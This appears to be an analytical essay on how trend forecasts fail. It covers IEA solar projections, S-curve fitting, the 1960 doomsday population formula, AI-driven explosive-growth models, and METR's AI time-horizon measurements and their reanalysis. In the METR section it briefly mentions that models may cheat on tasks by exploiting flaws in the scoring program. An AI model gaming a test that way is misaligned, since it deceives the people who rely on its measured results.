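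The agency also publishes real forecasts, and the defence doesn't apply to those. In 2018 it forecast 575 GW of new solar capacity from 2018 to 2023, according to pv magazine's *IEA low-balls solar growth (again)* (2018). The world installed more than twice as much. In May 2021 the agency raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent, Evans reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

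Some critics suspected a political motive. Hans-Josef Fell, the president of the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the agency reflected its member governments' commitment to fossil fuels. Hoekstra did not think established energy companies had manipulated the projections, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart*. A journal study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the agency had been largely accurate about total energy demand but had underestimated solar power. A forecaster who assumes that next year will resemble this one does well on total demand, which changes by a few percent a year, but makes large errors on anything that doubles every two or three years.

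### The slowdown of 2026

Annual solar additions may now really be levelling off. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reported that the trade association SolarPower Europe counted a record 664 GW of additions in 2025, but that growth slowed from 85 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. The association expects additions to fall 8 percent to 612 GW in 2026, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*.

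Most of the fall comes from China, which installed more than half of the world's new capacity in 2025. Developers there rushed to finish projects before China changed how it pays for renewable electricity that June. They connected 111 GW in May alone, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. Patel (2026), in *Chart*, found from official data that China added only 10 GW in April 2026, 79 percent less than a year earlier.

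Something similar happened in 2018, when China cut its solar subsidies. The IEA's *Renewable capacity growth worldwide stalled in 2018* reported that additions of all renewables had stopped growing at about 180 GW a year, after two decades of strong expansion. Two years later they reached 280 GW. Analysts disagree on whether solar additions fell in 2018. SolarPower Europe calls the decline forecast for 2026 the first in over twenty years, while the consultancy GlobalData, in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), calls it the first since 2018.

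GlobalData expects growth to resume from 2027. SolarPower Europe also expects growth, with a central forecast of 864 GW a year by 2030, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. The IEA's latest forecast is flat again. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency expects 3,600 GW of additions from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year.

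The agency has a better reason to forecast a plateau this time. In 2018 solar panels generated only about 2 percent of the world's electricity, so a shortage of customers could not have been holding back growth. By 2024 the share was about 7 percent and much higher in some countries, where panels at midday can already produce more than the grid can use. Batteries can move some of that power to the evening, but they add to the cost. Even so, if additions stay at 600 GW a year, that will be twelve times the rate the agency projected in early 2016.

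### Why the bend is hard to place

The IEA did not fit an S-curve to its data, but doing so would not have told it where the ceiling was. On a logistic curve the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If a is the growth rate at the very beginning, g the growth rate now and x the current level, the ceiling is

K = x / (1 − g/a)

Early on, g is almost equal to a, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, and a small error in g produces an enormous error in K. The table shows this for a quantity that initially grew by 40 percent a year, a plausible rate for solar additions in the early 2000s.

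| Growth rate now | Share of ceiling reached | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 39.6% | 1% | × 100 |
| 38% | 5% | × 20 |
| 36% | 10% | × 10 |
| 30% | 25% | × 4 |
| 20% | 50% | × 2 |

An S-curve that starts out growing at 40 percent has slowed only to 38 percent when it reaches 5 percent of its ceiling. Nobody could detect that slowdown in the solar data, where growth has swung between 12 and 85 percent within three years. An analyst who measured 39.6 percent instead of 38 would put the ceiling five times too high, and one who measured slightly more than 40 would find no ceiling.

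The formula gives absurd results when applied to the recent solar figures. Growth of 85 percent in 2023 implies no ceiling. Growth of 32 percent in 2024 implies that additions will level off at about 3,000 GW a year, and 12 percent in 2025 implies about 950 GW. A proper statistical fit would use all the years together, so its estimate would vary less, but it would still depend heavily on the latest few years because only they show any sign of a bend.

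Alexander suggests that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, citing epidemics as an example. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested how much such understanding helps a forecaster, using the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, infected people pass on the virus until they recover or die, and a lockdown moves healthy people out of its reach, although some later return. A lockdown always slows the growth in infections. They peak and decline if it is strict enough and otherwise settle into a second, slower exponential, but the two outcomes look alike for a while.

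The researchers fitted this model to the Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the lockdown. The model fitted the data well, but it gave only a 26 percent chance that infections would peak because of the lockdown. With the middle estimate for each parameter, the doubling time would have lengthened from less than two days to about a month, but infections would have kept growing. They peaked around 18 April. The government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which may have caused the peak, so the outcome doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

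Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated artificial data from their own model, with no errors or gaps, and fitted the model to the growth phase of that data. The fits still allowed widely different futures, and more days of data did not always narrow the range. They concluded that forecasters can give probabilities for different outcomes but cannot calculate the turning point before it arrives.

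An S-curve can also fit very well for decades and still have the wrong ceiling. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve had an inflection point in 1914 and a ceiling of about 197 million people. The table compares it with later censuses, excluding Alaska and Hawaii, as they did.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
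|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 178 |
| 1970 | 168 | 202 |
| 2020 | 190 | 329 |

In 1950, after forty years, the curve was off by less than 2 percent, so anyone checking it had good reason to trust the ceiling. The population passed that ceiling in the late 1960s. Birth rates had risen after the Second World War, and immigration later increased. Pearl and Reed had warned that their forecast assumed no great change in conditions, but they could not have predicted such a change from the earlier censuses.

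### How well simple extrapolation works

Solar power is an extreme case, and people tell the story because the forecasts were so wrong. A fairer test would take many technologies and check what happened to all of their trends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For a given past year, they calculated the average rate at which a technology's cost had fallen over the previous five years, and forecast that it would keep falling at that rate. Then they compared the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

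Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Costs were about as likely to fall faster than the trend as slower. Over longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though there were fewer data. This gives critics of exponentialism some support, but only for long forecasts.

The errors grew quickly with time. Farmer and Lafond treated each technology's cost as a random walk, which moves along a trend but gets a random push every year. The pushes accumulate, so a technology that falls behind has no tendency to catch up. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to

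τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the random pushes and the second from misjudging the slope of the trend. The second becomes the larger one as soon as the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. With five years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is roughly ten times the error one year ahead. The real errors were somewhat larger than this formula gives, because good and bad years tended to come in runs, but they grew with time in much the same way.

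Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because the costs of those 13 had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which ones to drop. The test therefore measures how reliable trends are among technologies that did improve, and it probably makes extrapolation look a little more reliable than it is.

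For solar panels, the method gave a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013. It gave a two-in-three chance of a price between about 5 and 42 cents, and a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt, well below the 27 cents that the trend implied for that year. The price was that low partly because a glut had left many manufacturers selling at a loss.

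Experts with detailed models did much worse. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Panel prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year since 1980, so extending that trend would have given a more accurate forecast than any of the 2,905.

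Way and colleagues based their own forecasts on Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. Koomey thought the IEA had neglected this pattern. Wright's law differs from extending a cost trend over time because it predicts that costs will stop falling if production stops. But production usually grows exponentially, and then the two methods give nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the methods and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors were in the same direction and of similar size.

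### From solar panels to AI

A watt from a solar panel in 1980 is the same as a watt today, so researchers can track the price per watt over decades. Farmer and Lafond call such measures invariant units and say that a lack of them is a problem throughout technology forecasting. A television set from 1950, for example, is hardly the same product as one from 2010. AI capability presents a similar problem. When a test becomes too easy for models, researchers need a harder one, and nobody knows how many points on the old test equal one point on the new one.

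Solar power also has a market of known size. An analyst in 2018 could have looked up the world's electricity use and seen that solar panels supplied only a small part of it. That would have ruled out a very low ceiling, though it would not have given an exact one. There is no such figure for AI, so someone who fits an S-curve to AI progress, as the Wharton researchers did with METR's chart, has to estimate the ceiling from the bend in the data, which is the least reliable way to find it.

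This uncertainty favours neither side. The IEA's record is a good reason to distrust claims that growth is levelling off now, but it isn't evidence that AI will keep improving for as long as solar power kept growing. Farmer and Lafond's results suggest assuming at first that a trend will continue at its present rate for some years. They tested steady exponential trends, so their results don't support forecasts in which the growth rate itself rises.

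They also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the least predictable. The random yearly variation was typically about three quarters as large as the yearly improvement. AI has improved much faster than solar panels, and most of its trends go back less than ten years. The solar forecast was based on 33 years of price changes, and its likely range for 17 years ahead still ran from 5 to 42 cents.

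## World population and the forecast date of 13 November 2026

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that growth will keep speeding up. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. The paper's full title, in the journal *Science*, gave the day as Friday, 13 November. The population researcher Joel Cohen told Gibbs, for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), that the exact day was a joke, because it was the birthday of the lead author, the physicist Heinz von Foerster. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the curve was serious work, and it matched the real population fairly well for another thirty years.

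### The 1960 formula

The formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is about one divided by the years left, and the doubling time is about half the years left. In 1960 that meant growth of 1.5 percent a year and a doubling time of 34 years. By 2016 the population would have been doubling every five years and by the end of 2025 every six months, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

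The table compares the formula's values with the actual population. The actual figures up to 2020 come from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth*, and the July 2026 figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
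| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 (July) | 480 | 8.3 |

The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still higher than predicted in 1994, about halfway to the final date. Yet the growth rate had peaked in 1963, at 2.3 percent a year, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). Other estimates of the peak range from 2.1 to 2.2 percent, all in the 1960s. The growth rate therefore stopped rising within about a decade of the paper, probably within three or four years.

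This discrepancy was not yet clear from the total population in 1990, which was 6 percent above the formula, less than the typical error of 7 percent in the original fit. But the population had grown by only 1.8 percent a year during the 1980s, while the formula required 2.7 percent by 1990. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) reports that the fastest doubling in history, from 2.5 to 5 billion, took 37 years and ended in 1987. The United Nations now expects the next doubling to take more than 70 years, compared with only 20 under the formula.

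A simple exponential forecast would have been much more accurate. The population grew by about 1.8 percent a year in the 1950s, and extending that rate from 1960 gives about 10 billion people in 2026, which is roughly a fifth too high.

Von Foerster and colleagues justified their confidence by calculating that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast extended the data by only 4 percent when measured in years, adding 68 to nearly two thousand. But the population had doubled only four or five times since the year 1, and the formula predicted infinitely many doublings in the next 68 years.

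### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot knew about S-curves when they made the forecast in 1960. They mentioned that populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow them, because crowding makes each individual less likely to survive and reproduce. They argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger human population can form a larger coalition against nature, they reasoned, so the growth rate might rise with the number of people instead of falling.

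Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) turned this loose idea into an economic model. Following Thomas Malthus, the model assumes that whenever people have more than they need to live on, the population grows until the surplus is gone. It also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it.

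Let A be the level of technology and p the population. The amount of land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less. If land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, output is

Y = A × p^(2/3)

and income per person is A divided by the cube root of p. The population settles where this income is just enough to live on, so p is proportional to A³. Technology that improves by 1 percent can therefore support about 3 percent more people. The second part of the model makes A grow at a rate gp, where g is the research productivity of one person. Combining the two gives

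dp/dt = 3gp²

which is the hyperbolic law. No individual has to become cleverer for growth to accelerate.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain twice as hard. The same doubling lets the land support eight times as many people, so technology still improves four times as fast as before. In this model, growth stops accelerating only if each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain at least eight times as hard.

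Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. On average, the yearly growth rate was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The 1960 formula implies almost the same increase, 0.55 percentage points.

He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another around 10,000 BC. If all four started with similar technology and populations in proportion to their land, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania had only a few thousand inhabitants, who lacked the boomerangs and spear-throwers of the Australian mainland and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The probability of four regions falling in this order by chance is 1 in 24.

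Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, such as in how many plants and animals were suitable for farming, where the Old World had more. Kremer's equations also gave the Americas a density of only 0.056, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. The Malthusian half of the loop has broader support. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before the industrial era and found that better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but not with significantly higher incomes.

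### The demographic transition

The loop broke because of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. For most of history women had many children, but so many of the children died that the population hardly grew. Better food, sanitation and medicine then lowered death rates, while families stayed large for some decades. The gap between births and deaths produced the rapid growth of the twentieth century. Growth slowed once birth rates fell too.

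In Kremer's full model, the feedback loop between population and technology would itself lead to slower population growth. The simple version assumes that the population catches up with technology immediately, but people can have only so many children. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the land can support 3 percent more people each year, and the world's population never grew that fast. The difference went into higher incomes, and richer parents then chose smaller families. Economists give several reasons for this, including that higher wages make the time spent raising children more expensive and that parents spend more on educating each child. Beyond a certain income, further technological progress slowed population growth instead of speeding it up.

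Von Foerster and colleagues considered smaller families only as something society would have to impose. They wrote that stabilising the population meant reducing the average family to just over two children, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. The measures they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Average fertility has since fallen to about 2.2 children per woman or less, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). China used coercion, but birth rates also fell in most countries that did not. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

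Demographers had already watched the demographic transition happen in Europe, and they studied births and deaths rather than the shape of the population curve. In the late 1950s, the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was closer to the actual 6.1 billion than the formula's 6.9 billion.

The world's population is growing by about 0.8 percent a year. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to Red Star News (红星新闻), a paper co-written by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde predicts a peak of only 9.0 billion in 2056.

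### AI workers in place of people

Some researchers think the loop stopped only because one link broke, and that AI could replace that link. Scott Alexander argued this in *1960* (2019). Economic growth used to produce more people and therefore more inventors. Now it mostly makes people richer, but AI might make it possible to turn money into researchers again.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) repeated von Foerster's exercise with the value of world output, which Roodman considers a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy. His data run from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people each produced perhaps $400 worth of goods a year, to 2019. His model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry over into later years. Output in the model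 still goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

He explains the acceleration with an example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy can triple each input in the next generation, which raises output ninefold to 36. If technology instead improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment, as in the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, runaway growth disappears.

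Roodman regards the infinite output in his model as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important when growth is fast, such as the time people need to adopt an invention. In one version he added natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will happen, most plausibly through AI.

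Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate it would double in less than three years, compared with more than twenty at 3 percent. Anyone who forecasts such growth has to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the previous ten thousand. Davidson attributes the change to the demographic transition. Societies could once turn extra output into more workers, more capital and better technology, but growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer produced extra workers.

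If AI could do all the work that people do, Kremer's equations would apply again, with the cost of running an AI worker replacing the food a person needs to live. Companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each produced more than it cost, and better technology would make more of them worth running. The AI workforce could also grow faster than a human one, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while software can run on new computers as soon as they are built. The limit on population growth that eventually ended Kremer's loop would therefore not apply, although the supply of chips and power stations would still limit growth.

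This argument holds only if AI can replace people across the whole economy, including in research. A tool that makes human researchers 20 percent more productive gives progress a single boost, but it doesn't turn output into more researchers.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The value of the historical pattern as evidence depends on whether growth really accelerated steadily, and the evidence for the distant past is poor. There are no censuses from before about 200 BC, so historians estimate populations from archaeological remains. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer used, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population and growth, and he found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates. This is a good answer to concerns about random errors,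 but it doesn't address mistakes that all the estimates share.

Roodman's result is also less independent of Kremer's than it appears. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so his output figures for those centuries largely reflect population estimates.

The table compares actual population growth with growth at 0.52 percent a year per billion people, using the population in the middle of each period. It is calculated from Kremer's figures, with the present day added.

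| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.008% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.29% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% | 0.57% |
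| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 0.8% | 4.3% |

The rule works well from 1750 to 1990 and badly before that. After farming spread, the population grew several times faster than the rule predicts. In the first millennium AD it grew only about a third as fast as in the millennium before, even though there were far more people to have ideas. The fit looks better in Kremer's statistics because the recent figures, which are by far the largest, dominate them. When he gave long periods more weight, population explained 62 percent of the variation, down from 92 percent.

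The economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into a few eras of roughly exponential growth, with the growth rate rising suddenly at the start of farming and again at the start of industry. In his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters and gatherers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years since industrialisation. Roodman's own check gives this view some support. He fitted his model to the data before each date and then compared the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low relative to them. If growth were a smooth process with random shocks, the predictions should not miss in the same direction so many times in a row.

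Hanson's reading doesn't rule out explosive growth, since AI could cause another jump. But two jumps in human history are too few to predict when the next will come. Roodman's date of 2047 deserves little more trust than von Foerster's. To stay on Roodman's fitted curve, world output would have to reach $500 trillion in 2037, growing by an average of about 11 percent a year from 2019. Output doubled in the 19 years before that, growing by less than 4 percent a year.

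### What could stop an AI loop

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could make economic growth about ten times faster. The objections include regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend, and the possibility that automation will spread slowly. They concluded that none of the nine decisively rules out explosive growth. They consider such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think nobody should be highly confident of it.

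Of these, bottlenecks seem to deserve the most weight, because history is less reassuring about them than it first appears. Land was a bottleneck in Kremer's model too. With land accounting for a third of production, doubling the workforce raises output by only 59 percent, and technology has to make up the rest. Technology did make up the rest, but it took centuries. An economy that doubles every three years would have to expand its energy supply, mines and factories at a similar pace or learn to need less of them. A shortage that takes ten years to overcome would hold it back for most of that time.

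The population case is strong evidence for the trend objection. A formula that fitted two thousand years of data failed almost immediately after publication, and studying the curve more closely would not have revealed why. The case is weaker evidence for the feedback objection, because inventions kept raising output after the 1960s, but people stopped using the extra output to raise more children.

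Growth in an AI loop would depend on decisions by owners and governments rather than by families. Owners can stop adding AI systems when an extra one no longer earns back its cost, and governments can restrict how many systems owners build or what work the systems do. A chart of past growth would not reveal either decision in advance.

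## METR's chart of the tasks AI can complete

METR's chart plots the time horizon of each leading AI model against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Many forecasts rest on that line. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario uses the chart, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. If forecasters have mistaken an S-curve for an exponential, the mistake should show up in this chart, and Ge and colleagues think it does.

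### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than a working day. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. If it can't get reliable times for a task, an expert estimates how long it would take. An AI model equipped with software tools then attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating,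 such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. The equation also describes a logistic curve, but this curve shows how one model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, whereas the S-curve in the dispute shows progress over the years.

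Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. It completes 77 percent of 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is 12 minutes. A user who needs that level of reliability would therefore put the model's horizon at a fifth of the headline figure.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR thinks someone who already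 knew the code would often be faster.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. A month is about 167 working hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at seven months per doubling.

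Progress turned out to be faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks that take a person at least eight hours as the previous version. The table gives the doubling time in days for trend lines that include different sets of models.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
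| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The growth rate had risen on both sets of tasks, but switching to the new set also shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models, had the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the eight-hour group and relied on estimates for the others.

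The new tasks also soon became too easy for the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

That February result led Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had joined METR, to give up a prediction she had made in January. She had expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative", because the record had risen from five hours to about twelve in two and a half months. She also warned that the measurements had become very noisy.

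*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, introduced harder tasks. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is close to Cotra's January estimate, although METR has changed the tasks since then. She may have revised her forecast too far because of one imprecise measurement.

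A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is roughly half the original figure but longer than the 89 days in the table. METR used different tasks for the two estimates, though. The chart gives good evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but it doesn't show that growth is still speeding up.

Models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check the answer but hard when it takes months to learn whether a research idea was good. Still, within a year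 the best models had improved at designing tests from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

### The Wharton reanalysis

Ge and colleagues used METR's original data on the 15 models that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a single S-curve to the models' horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

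They also fitted a more complicated model, in which a language model's basic ability and its trained ability to reason step by step follow separate curves. A model's horizon is then

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

where b is the base ability available at the model's release date, r is the reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For models without reasoning training, r is zero. The two abilities multiply because reasoning is of little use to a weak model but makes a strong one much stronger. With an S-curve for each, the inflection points fell on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base ability was flattening.

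The table shows how far each curve was from METR's measured horizons. The last column, the square root of the error, gives the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

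The single S-curve has a much smaller squared error in minutes, but this measure favours it. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 percent adds about 300 to the total, while giving GPT-2 a horizon of one minute, when it could only manage tasks of a few seconds, adds less than 1. An S-curve that bends in June 2025 and passes near that year's models would give GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute in March 2023, around a tenth of what METR measured, but this would barely increase the curve's total error.

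The researchers also scored each curve on the same 15 points they had used to fit it, so all the errors are in-sample. They acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. They had too few models to hold any back, so a real test of the curves required later models.

### The implied ceiling

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling of their S-curve, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or a little under three and a half hours.

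| Model | METR's estimate | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Best public model (November 2026 update) | 27 hours | 8 |

METR published the figure for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. That result alone could not refute the S-curve, because its confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The Opus 4.6 result is stronger evidence against the curve. METR tested that model on the newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, so a fair comparison should perhaps raise the S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage. That would put the ceiling at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6. Later results are far above the single S-curve.

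The two-part model allowed for more growth, so it should be tested separately. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives between four and five hours by that date. In the model, reasoning ability was then just past its inflection point, so it could at most double again, and base ability had little growth left. The model's ceiling should therefore be below about ten hours, but METR reported 27 hours in November.

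METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months would have put the horizon at about seven hours by November 2026. That forecast was too low by a factor of four, and the S-curve's by a factor of eight.

The paper also contains a theorem about the product of k technologies, each following a logistic S-curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its components, and the proportional growth rate of a logistic curve always falls. The product therefore grows fastest at the start, before any component flattens. It slows as each one flattens and levels off after the last. With four components, the doubling time is a third longer than at the start once one has flattened, twice as long after two and four times as long after three.

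METR found that growth sped up, with the doubling time falling from 196 days to about half that. Ge and colleagues offer their theorem as support for a coming plateau, but it describes a process that can never speed up. The formula they fitted can accommodate METR's result better, because the factor 1 + γ₂r starts at 1 and barely grows until reasoning becomes important. A new technology like reasoning can raise the growth rate for a while, which is probably what happened in 2024.

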